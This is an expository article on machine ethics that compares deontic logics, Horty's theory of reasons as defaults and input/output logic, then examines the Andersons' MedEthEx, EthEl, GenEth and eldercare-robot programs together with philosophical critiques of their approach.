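- r3: lifeguard ⇝ ¬stop

Rule r3 blocks the duty to stop, since r2 is not superior to it. But r2 still blocks the duty to go on, so you may do either. If the designer adds r3 > r2, then r3 defeats r2, the only rule against going on, and you ought to keep your promise to meet Emma. This duty comes from r1, since r3 is a defeater and can only block conclusions.

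If the lifeguard then gets into difficulty and calls for help, a fourth rule restores the duty to stop, provided it is superior to r3. At each stage the designer adds to the list without changing the earlier rules.

The example works because its two duties concern the same act. If the designer had written "you ought to meet Emma" and "you ought to rescue Max" as separate conclusions, the logic would have derived both, since neither is the negation of the other. The designer would have to add to the rules that you cannot do both. Nair and Horty point out that establishing this may take some reasoning, for example about whether a bus could still get you to lunch. That reasoning has to come before you decide what you ought to do, or you might decide that you ought to do both and conclude that both must be possible.

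### Weak and strong permission

The care robot's permission to switch on the bedroom light is weak because it rests only on the absence of a prohibition. Strong permission requires a norm that explicitly allows the act. For example, a building-site sign reading "No admittance. Authorised personnel only" gives authorised personnel strong permission to enter. Anything obligatory is weakly permitted, but it is strongly permitted only if a norm explicitly allows it.

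Governatori and colleagues explain why an ordinary rule cannot always express a strong permission. Suppose U-turns are forbidden at traffic lights unless a sign allows them. If a designer writes the exception as an obligation and ranks it above the prohibition, every driver who sees the sign has to make a U-turn. A defeater lifts the prohibition without requiring a U-turn. Governatori and colleagues also introduce special rules for permissions, which work almost the same way as defeaters but can list several permissions in order of preference.

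Conflicting rules can accidentally create weak permissions when neither rule has priority. For example, if one rule forbids vehicles from entering a park, another requires them to enter in an emergency, and nobody has specified which prevails, an ambulance may either enter or stay out. A designer who sees only this result cannot tell whether the permission was intended or arose because the rules were never ranked.

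New norms also affect the two kinds of permission differently. If the hospital later bans robots from switching on lights at night, the robot loses its weak permission. A strong permission would block the ban unless the hospital stated that the ban was superior.

The logic separates exceptions from violations. For example, a 2009 Australian statute forbids people to engage in credit activities without a licence, with a civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units. Governatori and colleagues write this as one rule with two ordered conclusions, the prohibition and then the penalty, which takes effect if someone violates the prohibition. A separate rule overrides this one and permits credit activities for anyone with a licence, so the prohibition doesn't apply to them. An unlicensed lender is still bound by the prohibition and also owes the penalty. In the answer set programs of Gupta and colleagues,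 by contrast, both the exception and the violation cancelled the duty.

### Reasons as defaults

The philosopher John Horty based a different design on *default logic*, which computer scientists use to reason with incomplete information. A default rule X → Y lets us conclude Y from X unless something defeats it. In Horty's theory, X is then a reason for Y. Max's drowning is a reason to rescue him because it is the premise of such a rule.

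*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) gives the formal version. A default theory consists of background information, a set of default rules and a priority order on the rules. A *scenario* is any selection of the rules, and three definitions determine which selections are acceptable:

- *Triggered* rules are those whose premises follow from the background information and the conclusions of the selected rules.
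- *Conflicted* rules are those whose conclusions contradict what the selected rules imply.
- *Defeated* rules are those whose conclusions contradict a triggered rule of higher priority, given the background information.

A *proper scenario* is, roughly, one that contains all the triggered rules that are neither conflicted nor defeated. It is the selection an ideal reasoner would make. The background information can include the fact that you cannot both meet Emma and rescue Max, so the conflict between these two separate duties can be derived within the logic. Both rules are triggered, but the rule about drowning has priority, so in the only proper scenario you ought to rescue Max.

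A theory can have more than one proper scenario. Nair and Horty imagine that you have promised a private dinner tonight to each of two identical twins, who would be equally disappointed if you cancelled. Neither promise has priority, so there are two proper scenarios, one for each dinner. Horty offers two ways to derive obligations in such cases, according to a review of his book *Reasons as Defaults* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. On the *credulous* reading, something is obligatory if at least one acceptable outcome supports it, so you ought to dine with the first twin and you ought to dine with the second. This is a real moral conflict, but it does not make everything obligatory, because the logic never combines the two outcomes. On the *sceptical* reading, only what every outcome supports is obligatory, so you ought to dine with one twin or the other.

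Defeasible deontic logic would handle this case worse because, with unranked rules for and against each dinner, it would derive no obligation to dine with either twin, so you could stay at home. Piazza and Sabatini reject sceptical reasoning about norms in general because they think it discards viable obligations too early. The credulous reading keeps them, but a machine using it would still need a way to choose between the twins, such as tossing a coin.

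Horty also lets the priorities depend on the circumstances. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) distinguishes *fixed priority* theories, in which the priorities never change, from *variable priority* theories, in which reasons determine them. For example, a soldier may put a colonel's order above a major's because the colonel has the higher rank. In *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), Horty shows how default rules can set the priorities among other default rules.

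Isaac Asimov's 1942 story *Runaround* illustrates why this flexibility might be needed. Asimov's robots must protect humans, obey orders and protect themselves, in that order. A robot called Speedy is sent to fetch selenium from a dangerous deposit but circles it endlessly. Its owners have strengthened the third law, self-protection, because the robot was expensive, and the order to fetch the selenium was too weak. Neufeld (2023) points out in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a simple ranking of the three laws cannot account for this behaviour.

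A reason can also stop applying even when no stronger reason defeats it. If Emma tells you that she no longer wants lunch, your promise stops being a reason to go, even if you have nothing else to do. Philosophers call this *undercutting*. Horty's theory treats it separately from defeat by a stronger reason.

### Norms that are neither true nor false

Standard deontic logic treats "you ought to keep your promises" as a sentence that can be true or false. A report that a legal code requires this can be true or false, but it is less clear that the requirement itself can. According to *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017), most presentations of deontic logic ignore this distinction. David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced *input/output logic* in 2000 to preserve it. They represent a norm as a pair (a, x), meaning that x ought to be the case in situation a. The pair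 is not a sentence, so it has no truth value. The logic applies a set of norms to input facts and outputs obligations.

*A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen, 2025) describes four basic versions of input/output logic. The simplest applies each norm to the facts once. The second allows reasoning by cases, so if a or b is true, and one norm requires x given a while another requires y given b, the output includes "x or y". The third feeds its output back in as input, so if a promise creates a duty to visit and a visit requires a phone call, it derives a duty to phone. The fourth combines reasoning by cases with this reuse of output. In all four, facts do not automatically become obligations. Even if someone has killed, the norm against killing still produces an obligation not to kill. Writing that norm as an ordinary "if ... then" sentence would produce a contradiction.

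Conflicting norms still make these versions explode, so in 2001 Makinson and van der Torre added *constraints*, statements that the output must be consistent with. If the full set of norms produces an inconsistent output, the logic uses the largest subsets that produce a consistent one. In the canal example, the constraint is that you cannot both meet Emma and rescue Max. Two subsets qualify, each with one norm, and a priority order can select the one that requires the rescue. Without an order, the user can again choose between credulous and sceptical output.

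The same method handles Chisholm's case if the constraint is that Jones does not go. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) traces this choice to Hansson's idea that the input is settled. The logic drops the norm that Jones ought to go, keeps the two conditional norms, and derives that he ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. Steen notes that the violated duty is missing from the output, although in principle it is still in force.

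Input/output logic can express more than defeasible deontic logic because its norms can contain any formula of propositional logic, including Smith's "join the military or perform alternative service". Lawyers and computer scientists have used a version of it to encode much of the European Union's data protection law. But input/output logic is much slower when norms conflict. In the worst case, Steen's basic procedure has to test every subset of the norms, which for 30 norms means more than a billion tests. Steen describes shortcuts that help in practice but don't improve the worst case.

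Conclusions are also harder to explain in constrained input/output logic than in defeasible deontic logic, which gives a derivation that an inspector can follow from rule to rule. Steen reports that constrained input/output logic has no known proof theory, and Piazza and Sabatini consider proof systems for the whole input/output family to be at an early stage. Steen's program, *rio*, can at least list all the obligations in a new situation. With a method that only checks one proposed obligation at a time, an agent would have to guess what its duties might be and could miss an important one.

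### When two weaker reasons outweigh a stronger one

All three designs can use a priority order on single norms, but such an order doesn't capture the combined weight of several reasons. In an example from Nair and Horty, a man is invited to a distant relative's wedding at an inconvenient time. Two of his aunts will be there. Seeing either aunt alone would not be worth the trip, but seeing both would be. His reason to stay at home therefore outranks each of his two reasons to go, but not both together. A logic that compares the reasons one at a time gives the wrong result, that he should stay at home.

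Defeasible logic lets several rules together defeat the opposing rules, but each opposing rule must still be outranked by a single rule. In Maher's example, a platypus has fur and is a monotreme, which are reasons to classify it as a mammal, but it also lays eggs and has a bill, which are reasons not to. If being a monotreme outranks laying eggs, and having fur outranks having a bill, the logic concludes that the platypus is a mammal, although neither reason outranks both opposing ones. Combining rules in this way does not help in the wedding case, because neither aunt is a reason that outranks the inconvenience of the trip.

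No method that uses only the order of single reasons can solve this problem. A second guest could have the same three reasons in the same order but be less fond of the aunts, and so not make the trip even to see both. Such a method would give both guests the same answer, but the first should go and the second should not. The objection also applies to versions of input/output logic that rank whole sets of norms but calculate that ranking from the order of single norms.

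One reply is to add a fourth reason, the prospect of seeing both aunts together, and rank it above the inconvenience of the trip. A programmer can do this in any of the three logics with one extra rule. But ten reasons have 1,013 combinations of two or more, and someone would have to decide which of them need a rule. Nair and Horty also doubt that the fourth reason could be independent of the two it combines.

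The alternative is to derive the strength of a combination of reasons from the strengths of its parts. This is difficult because those strengths do not always add, and two reasons for an action can even combine into a reason against it. For example, two symptoms may each suggest a different disease that a certain drug treats, but together suggest a third disease for which the drug is unsuitable. Nair and Horty knew of no successful account of which reasons combine and how strong the result is.

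A designer could also replace the order with numbers. If the penalty is 2 points for missing each aunt and 3 for making the trip, staying at home has a total penalty of 4 points and going has a penalty of 3. The weak constraints of Hatschka and colleagues add up penalties like this within each level of importance. Simple addition gives the right answer for the aunts but the wrong one for the symptoms. It also assumes that any two reasons are comparable. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in the Second World War torn between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. Nair and Horty suggest that his two duties come from such different sources that neither is stronger, nor are they equal. Unlike numerical weights, a priority order can leave such a pair unranked.

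## How did the Andersons turn Ross's duties into a program?

A designer must decide which priorities or penalties to give a machine. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, drew on judgements that ethicists share. They modelled their approach on John Rawls's *reflective equilibrium*, a method of generalising from judgements about cases, testing the result on further cases and revising it. Their programs ranged from a utilitarian calculator in 2004 to an eldercare robot in 2018.

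### JEREMY

Before they turned to Ross, the Andersons wrote JEREMY, a program based on Jeremy Bentham's hedonistic act utilitarianism, which counts everyone's pleasure equally. The user lists the possible actions and the people each would affect, and roughly estimates how pleasant or unpleasant each effect would be and how likely it is. As Anderson and colleagues explain, the program converts the pleasure estimate into a number from −2 to 2 and the likelihood into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products for each action and recommends the action with the highest total.

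Suppose a user asks whether to kill one person to save five, and enters every death as very unpleasant, every survival as very pleasant and every outcome as very likely. Each death contributes −1.6 and each survival 1.6. Killing scores 5 × 1.6 − 1.6 = 6.4, and refraining scores −6.4.

The Andersons thought a machine might follow this theory better than people do, because it calculates strictly and impartially. Verdicts like this one led them to give up the theory, but they still graded how strongly an act satisfies or violates a duty by the intensity and duration of its effects and the number of people affected.

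### MedEthEx

MedEthEx (2006) gives advice on a single dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health care worker recommended. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Trying again may be disrespectful, but the refusal may not be fully autonomous. Anderson and colleagues consider a refusal fully autonomous when the patient understands the situation, faces no outside pressure such as a lack of money, and is free of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

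The program scores both actions on three duties from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979):

- *Non-maleficence*: −2 means that the action will probably lead to severe, preventable harm, and +2 that it will probably prevent severe harm.
- *Beneficence*: −2 means that the other action would probably have improved the patient's life significantly, and +2 that this one will.
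- *Respect for autonomy*: trying again scores −1. Accepting scores +2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not.

The treatment may prevent no harm, some harm or severe harm, and may bring no benefit, some benefit or a great deal. The refusal is either fully autonomous or not. This makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases, and the Andersons gave the program the answers to four of them. The scores below are in the order of the list above.

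| Training case | Try again | Accept | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | (2, 2, −1) | (−2, −2, 2) | Accept |
| A patient believes false rumours about a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | Accept |
| A patient with incurable cancer denies having it and refuses chemotherapy that would add some months of life | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | Try again |
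| A patient, probably depressed, refuses simple surgery to remove a large facial growth | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | Try again |

No fixed positive weights for the duties fit these verdicts. Let A be the weight of autonomy and W the combined weight of the other two duties. In the antibiotic case, accepting wins only if 3A > 4W. In the chemotherapy case, trying again wins only if 2W > 2A, which means 4W > 4A. Together these imply 3A > 4A, which is impossible for a positive A.

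However, the result depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 8 instead of 2, weights of 1.1 for non-maleficence, 0.75 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy would reproduce the Andersons' answers in all 18 cases.

The Andersons used *inductive logic programming*, a kind of machine learning that finds logical rules to fit a set of examples. Their rules define the predicate supersedes(Action1, Action2), which is true when Action1 is ethically preferable to Action2. Each training case gives a positive example, in which the predicate is true, and swapping its two actions gives a negative one. The program searches for rules that cover every positive example and no negative one.

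It works with the differences between the actions' scores, Action1's minus Action2's. It learned that Action1 supersedes Action2 if at least one of these clauses holds:

- autonomy ≥ 3
- non-maleficence ≥ −1, beneficence ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1
- non-maleficence ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −2
- beneficence ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ −2

In the antibiotic case, the differences for accepting over trying again are (−4, −4, 3). The autonomy difference is 3, so accepting supersedes trying again. For trying again over accepting, the differences are (4, 4, −3), and the autonomy difference is too low to satisfy any clause. MedEthEx therefore advises the worker to accept the refusal, although the patient will probably die. It gives the same advice in Anderson and Anderson's milder version of the case, in which the antibiotic would only prevent minor complications.

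Under these clauses, the health care worker should accept the patient's refusal in 11 of the 18 cases and try again to change the patient's mind in the other 7. The clauses amount to the principle that a health care worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would violate non-maleficence at all or violate beneficence severely. The Andersons believed nobody had stated this principle before, though it was implicit in what ethicists said about cases.

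They also reported that it gives the correct answer in the 14 cases the program had not seen. Twelve of these were easy because their answers follow from the four training verdicts, on the simple assumption that a preferable action remains preferable if it does better on some duties and no worse on the rest. For example, if a worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal that leads to death, the worker should also accept one that leads to less harm. In the other two cases, the refusal is not fully autonomous and the treatment would prevent harm but bring no other benefit. The program had to guess in these cases, and it answered that the worker should try again.

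### EthEl and the medication robot

The Andersons reused the principle in EthEl, an eldercare system that decides when to remind a patient to take medicine and when to report a refusal to a supervisor, which takes the place of trying again. They then programmed the principle into Nao, a humanoid robot that could find the patient, bring the medicine, talk and send e-mail. Anderson and Anderson (2015) describe it in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* as, to their knowledge, the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle.

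The robot's program added time as a factor. A doctor tells the robot when the medicine is due, how much harm could follow from missing it, how much good taking it could do, and how many hours it would take for the harm to occur or the benefit to disappear. The robot uses this information to calculate how the duty scores change. For instance, if the greatest possible harm scores 2 and takes four hours to develop, a steady increase would add half a point an hour. The robot reminds the patient when the scores reach the point where the principle favours a reminder. It e-mails the doctor only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

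*Robot Be Good*, the Andersons' 2010 article in Scientific American, states the principle differently. Under this version, the robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever not doing so would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. The article drops the requirement that the refusal be less than fully autonomous, and the doctor's inputs include nothing about the patient's reasons. Taken literally, this version would have the robot report the religious patient who refuses an antibiotic, whereas MedEthEx would accept the refusal.

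The Andersons also imagined a fuller version of EthEl making its rounds in an assisted-living home. A resident who is busy talking puts off taking a medicine, and the robot accepts this because little is at stake. Later, when he will soon be in pain without the medicine, the robot reminds him again and he ignores the reminder. Accepting another delay would now violate non-maleficence, so the robot fetches a nurse.

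### GenEth

MedEthEx started with a fixed list of duties and a fixed scale for each. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, proposed learning these too, through a dialogue with ethicists. The result was GenEth, a program for building principles in any domain, which Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe in detail. It represents ethical problems as follows:

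- A *feature* is an ethically relevant aspect of an action, such as harm. An integer gives the degree to which it is present or absent.
- A *duty* is a duty to maximise or minimise a feature. GenEth infers which from the ethicist's verdict. If the better action has the feature, for example, the duty is to maximise it.
- An *action* is a list of integers showing how far it satisfies or violates each duty.
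- A *case* is a list of the differences between two actions' scores. Subtracting the worse action's scores from the better one's gives a positive case, and the reverse gives a negative case.
- A *principle* is a set of clauses joined by "or", each of which sets a lower bound for every difference.

With Δd for the difference on duty d and v for a lower bound, a principle p for n duties and m clauses has this form:

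p(a₁, a₂) ← (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ ∧ … ∧ Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,₁) ∨ … ∨ (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,ₘ ∧ … ∧ Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)

The ethicist enters cases one at a time. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist must add a feature that distinguishes them or use a wider range of scores. After each case, the program learns the principle again:

1. It starts with one clause in which every bound has its lowest possible value. This clause covers every case, positive or negative.
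2. It raises the bounds until the clause covers no negative case.
3. If the clause no longer covers some of the positive cases, it adds another clause and raises the bounds of that one until it covers no negative case but at least one of the remaining positive cases.
4. It repeats step 3 until the clauses together cover every positive case.

### Six driving cases

The paper's example is a car that can take control from its driver. It has duties to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. In case 2, the driver is drifting in and out of the lane. Taking control scores 1 for staying in lane and −1 for autonomy, while leaving the driver in control scores −1 and 1. The ethicist says the car should take control, so the scores for leaving the driver in control are subtracted from those for taking control, which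 gives 2 for staying in lane and −2 for autonomy. The table gives these differences for all six positive cases.

| Case | Right action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver avoids an object by moving into a clear lane | Leave control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver drifts in and out of lane | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | Leave control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
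| 4. Driver brakes for a bale of hay with a vehicle close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5. Driver speeds greatly for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver is about to hit a person and has not braked | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

After case 1, GenEth needs only one bound, autonomy ≥ −1. This excludes the negative case, in which the autonomy difference is −2.

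This clause is too broad, because in Case 2 it would leave the drifting driver in control. GenEth adds the bound lane ≥ −1 to exclude that verdict. The clause still does not cover the positive case, so GenEth adds another clause, lane ≥ 1. Case 3 introduces the duties about speed and harm, but the existing clauses give the right answer, so GenEth does not change them.

In case 4, those clauses would leave the driver in control, which is wrong again. After learning from all four cases, GenEth prefers an action if at least one of these clauses holds:

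- lane ≥ 1
- collision ≥ 1
- lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −3

This principle gives the ethicist's answer in cases 1 to 4, but it gets the next two wrong. In case 5, the differences for leaving the speeding driver in control are (0, 0, 2, −4, 0). They satisfy the last clause, since lane is 0, autonomy is 2 and harm is 0. The differences for taking control are (0, 0, −2, 4, 0), which satisfy no clause.

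In case 6, the driver is about to hit a person. The differences for leaving the driver in control are (0, 0, 2, 0, −2), which also satisfy the last clause because the harm difference of −2 is above the bound of −3. The differences for taking control are (0, 0, −2, 0, 2), which again satisfy no clause, so a car using this principle would let the driver hit the person.

Both errors come from the way the algorithm generalises. It raises a bound only when this is necessary to exclude a negative case, so a duty that the cases barely test has little or no influence. Speeding appeared only in case 3, where it was justified, so the principle contained no bound on speed. The only negative case that required a bound on harm had a difference of −4, and a bound of −3 was enough to exclude it.

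Adding cases 5 and 6 corrects both verdicts. The final principle prefers an action if any of these clauses holds:

- lane ≥ 1
- collision ≥ 1
- harm ≥ 1
- speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1
- lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1, speed ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −1

The principle still has gaps. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and the car could take control and steer back. Taking control might have a lane difference of 2 and a harm difference of −4. The clause lane ≥ 1 then supports taking control, and harm ≥ 1 supports leaving the driver alone. When clauses support both actions, the principle ranks neither above the other, so it gives the car no reason to let the driver save the child.

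Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases do not cover everything an assisted-driving system might face, and they call the principle's verdicts on untested cases provisional. MedEthEx learned from 4 of only 18 possible cases. The driving example allows 18,225 combinations of score differences, although many could never occur on a road. A principle can agree with every verdict it has learned from and still be dangerously wrong about the next case. Examining the principle won't reveal the error unless someone thinks of the missing case.

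### The Ethical Turing Test

Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by comparing its answers with a person's. The Andersons adapted the idea to ethics by comparing a machine's choices with those of ethicists in the same dilemmas. Their test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains for which GenEth had produced principles: medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered every question. They agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question.

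This figure overstates how well the principles extend to new cases. About 60% of the questions were training cases, for which GenEth had already received the answers. One of the five ethicists also worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. Without that ethicist's answers, the agreement rate is 85% (95 of 112). GenEth's dilemmas offer two actions, so random choices would match the ethicists' answers about half the time.

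Refusals of treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx had addressed, produced the most disagreement. The Andersons had chosen medical ethics partly because they expected more consensus there than elsewhere. They now suggested that designers were unlikely to use autonomous systems for such a sensitive question.

The test provides some evidence that ethicists outside the project share the judgements in GenEth's principles. It cannot establish that those judgements are correct, which is a problem for any method that relies on expert consensus. It also does not show that a robot would behave well, because the ethicists read descriptions of the situations, while a robot would have to recognise the situation and score its own actions.

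### The eldercare robot

The Andersons took up that last task with Vincent Berenz, a roboticist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports using the method in both a simulated and a physical robot. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) sets out how the robot makes decisions. The robot has ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "low battery" and "refused medication". It has seven duties and six possible actions: charge its battery, remind the patient, engage a patient who has not moved for some time, warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or look for another task.

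A decision tree uses the robot's perceptions to score every action on every duty. The tree was learned from examples that the project's ethicist provided. A principle with ten clauses then compares the actions in pairs to rank them, and the robot performs the highest-ranked one. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017) give an example in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* in which reminding the patient ranks first because it is the only action that keeps the robot's commitments.

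Suppose the robot has given the reminder, the patient has refused the medicine, and the battery is full. Warning the patient scores 1 for preventing harm, −1 for doing good and −1 for respecting autonomy. Notifying the overseer scores the same except for −2 on autonomy, so warning is better. The other four actions all score −1 for preventing harm. Under one clause, an action is better if it scores at least one point higher on preventing harm and not too far below on certain other duties. By this clause, warning is better than all four.

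Anderson and Anderson argued that a robot could justify its choice by citing the clause that decided it and the cases behind that clause. But Liao and colleagues write that the robot could not yet explain its actions, because much of the relevant knowledge was only implicit in the system. They translated its decisions into a formal system of arguments, in which the scores of each promising action support an argument for performing it, and each clause that ranks one action above another supports an argument against the lower one. In the refusal example, only the argument for warning is undefeated, and the defeated arguments show why the robot did not choose the other actions.

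Liao and colleagues also use arguments to resolve conflicting perceptions. For example, if sensor readings indicate that the battery is both low and fully charged, and the robot has information that the battery is faulty, it concludes that the battery is low. This helps establish the facts but doesn't correct the scores, so if the decision tree underestimates the harm of a missed dose, the principle will still rank the wrong action first.

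Few other groups had tested ethical robots. *Machine Ethics*, the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, counted five experimental demonstrations, including GenEth. Chen, Arkin and colleagues also guide a robot with cases, but they take the cases from several ethical frameworks because people disagree about which moral theory is correct (*Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*).

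The Andersons have since looked beyond ethicists for their cases. Their project website, Machine Ethics, lists 2020 work on using public opinion in policy decisions. In 2022 they joined a large group of psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists in writing *Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues), which proposes a computational version of reflective equilibrium. This method would draw on the judgements of both ethicists and ordinary people and examine the effects of the resulting principles. For example, it might seem reasonable for an algorithm that allocates donated kidneys to give priority to patients in better general health. If an evaluation showed that this disadvantaged poorer patients, who tend to have more illnesses, the algorithm's designers would have to revise the principle.

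## Are prima facie duties a sound basis for a machine's ethics?

The Andersons chose Ross's duties because they thought the theory was right, and not only because it was easy to adapt to a machine. They give the example of someone who has promised to clear their elderly parents' gutters today. As the person is leaving, a friend they owe a favour phones to ask for a lift because her car has broken down. A utilitarian would give the promise and the favour no weight in themselves, and someone who never breaks a promise would have to ignore how badly the friend is stranded. Under Ross's theory, which includes several duties, all of these considerations count.

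The Andersons also claimed that learning the weighing principle from cases has two advantages: the principle agrees with verdicts that ethicists already share, and people can inspect it. They decided against support vector machines, a statistical method that can also capture complicated relationships between duties, because the resulting models have almost no explanatory power, whereas a person can trace each clause of a GenEth principle to its training cases.

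### Can intuitions justify a verdict?

A principle learned from ethicists' verdicts is only as well justified as those verdicts. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that an intuition is not an argument. They cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details changed people's intuitions, and they doubt that professional ethicists do any better. Their evidence about ethicists is indirect. They acknowledge in a footnote that the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour rather than testing their intuitions about cases.

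The Andersons answered that people who have studied ethical questions for years become experts, and so judge dilemmas better than most people do. Reflective equilibrium also lets them correct mistakes, since they review any verdict that conflicts with the others. But this process only exposes inconsistency, so if all the ethicists share a prejudice and apply it consistently, GenEth will learn it.

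Hooker and Kim also think the Andersons' scores misrepresent autonomy. Suppose a company could raise its share price by testifying falsely against a manager and sending her to prison. If 10,000 people each gain one unit of benefit, the violation of her autonomy must score −10,001 to outweigh the benefit. If only one person gains, −2 is enough. The value of her autonomy should not depend on how many people profit from violating it.

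This would be a serious problem for a program that added up scores, which MedEthEx does not do. Under its clauses, an action that scores at least three points lower on autonomy than the alternative can never be preferable, however great its benefits. If the false testimony scored that low, the manager would be protected no matter how many shareholders stood to gain. This protection comes from the training cases, not the method. GenEth's driving principle contains the clause "lane ≥ 1", which favours taking control of the car however much this reduces the driver's autonomy.

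### Kantian tests in place of scores

Hooker and Kim propose testing a machine's rules for consistency instead. They start from the idea that people act for reasons, so every action has an *action plan* of the form C ⇒ A, meaning "if reasons C apply, do A". The tests apply to the programmer, who must be able to adopt the machine's rules ethically.

An ambulance driver with no patient on board uses the siren to get through heavy traffic to a meeting with the boss. If the driver would also use it when late to collect the children, the real plan is more general and does not depend on the boss or the traffic: "If it is really important to be on time, I will be late without the siren, and I can get away with using it, I will use it."

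The *generalisation test* asks whether the plan could still work if everyone with the same reasons followed it. Let C(a) mean that the reasons apply to agent a, and A(a) that a performs the action. Let Poss(S) mean that S is physically possible, and ◇S that the agent can rationally believe S. A plan passes only if:

◇Poss(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

The driver's plan fails because, if every ambulance driver in a hurry used the siren, the city would crack down and the driver could no longer get away with it. A plan to use the siren only for meetings with the boss in heavy traffic would pass, because such occasions are too rare to provoke a crackdown. Hooker and Kim therefore insist on testing the most general plan that truly describes the agent's reasons.

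They add two more tests. A plan fails the *joint autonomy test* if the agent must accept that the plan could apply at the same time as other people's plans and would prevent them from carrying those plans out. Pulling a pedestrian off an empty road fails, because it interferes with the pedestrian's plan to cross when no cars are coming. Pulling the same pedestrian out of the path of an unseen car passes, because the pedestrian never planned to cross in front of a car. The *utilitarian test* requires that the agent can rationally believe that no other plan that passes the first two tests would produce more utility.

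Hooker and Kim apply their tests to a patient who refuses a medicine that would only make him more comfortable. The Andersons score each action on non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. Notifying the overseer gets (0, 1, −2), not notifying gets (0, −1, 2), and their correct answer is not to notify. Hooker and Kim reply that notifying does not violate autonomy, even if the patient would prefer that the overseer not know, because a preference is not a plan of action. They assume that notifying passes the generalisation test and produces more utility, so their tests imply that the system should notify. If notifying would lose the patient privileges, it could interfere with his plans to use them, unless he had given informed consent to that arrangement.

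This is a narrow idea of autonomy. A robot that told the neighbours about the refusal would not interfere with any of the patient's actions either, so any objection would have to come from the other two tests. Hooker and Kim say their method needs human judgement only in matters of fact. But the agent decides what counts as utility, which is an ethical choice, and someone must identify the agent's true reasons. The ambulance case shows that a slightly different description of those reasons can reverse the verdict.

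### One duty instead of several

In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, Lucas and Comstock (2015) criticise the Andersons from a utilitarian position. The Andersons had praised Ross's theory for allowing "needed exceptions" to simpler theories. Lucas and Comstock argue that this begs the question. People do make exceptions for promises and rights, but a moral theory has to settle whether they should, so the exceptions cannot count as evidence for the theory that permits them.

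Lucas and Comstock defend *satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism*. The theory is hedonistic because it treats happiness as the only good, and act utilitarian because it judges each act by its consequences. It is satisficing because it accepts an option that is good enough, even if another is better. Lucas and Comstock call a decision adequate if it makes some people happier without making anyone unhappy. They imagine an agent called HedonMed that would calculate which actions meet this standard, and use rules of thumb when it lacked time or information. This follows the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that people should rely on everyday moral rules except when they can reason carefully about consequences.

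Lucas and Comstock's main case is Edith, an elderly patient who has not taken her medicine. At first the delay does no harm, and a reminder would only make her feel less in control, so both EthEl and HedonMed leave her alone. As the danger grows, both remind her and eventually notify someone. They conclude that their theory gives the intuitively correct verdict without using prima facie duties.

The two systems differ if Edith understands the danger and still refuses. As Lucas and Comstock interpret EthEl, it would never override a fully autonomous decision. HedonMed would do so on the rare occasions when her welfare required it, because Lucas and Comstock hold that an agent satisfies the duty to respect autonomy whenever it satisfices welfare. MedEthEx's first training case is a hard test of this view. A patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic for religious reasons, and the ethicists accept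 the refusal. HedonMed would have to override it unless the distress of being overruled outweighed the loss of the patient's life. Lucas and Comstock decline to discuss religious refusals, so the agreement they claim does not cover the case where the theories are most likely to disagree.

Their definition also has trouble with one of their own examples, in which Paul has mild pain and Peter will die without the drug that would relieve Paul's pain. They say a doctor should give the drug to Peter. But this leaves Paul in pain, so if that counts as making him unhappy, neither choice is adequate. Their conclusion gives the agent a duty to produce the greatest good, which does favour Peter. But that is ordinary utilitarianism, which also recommends killing one person to save five.

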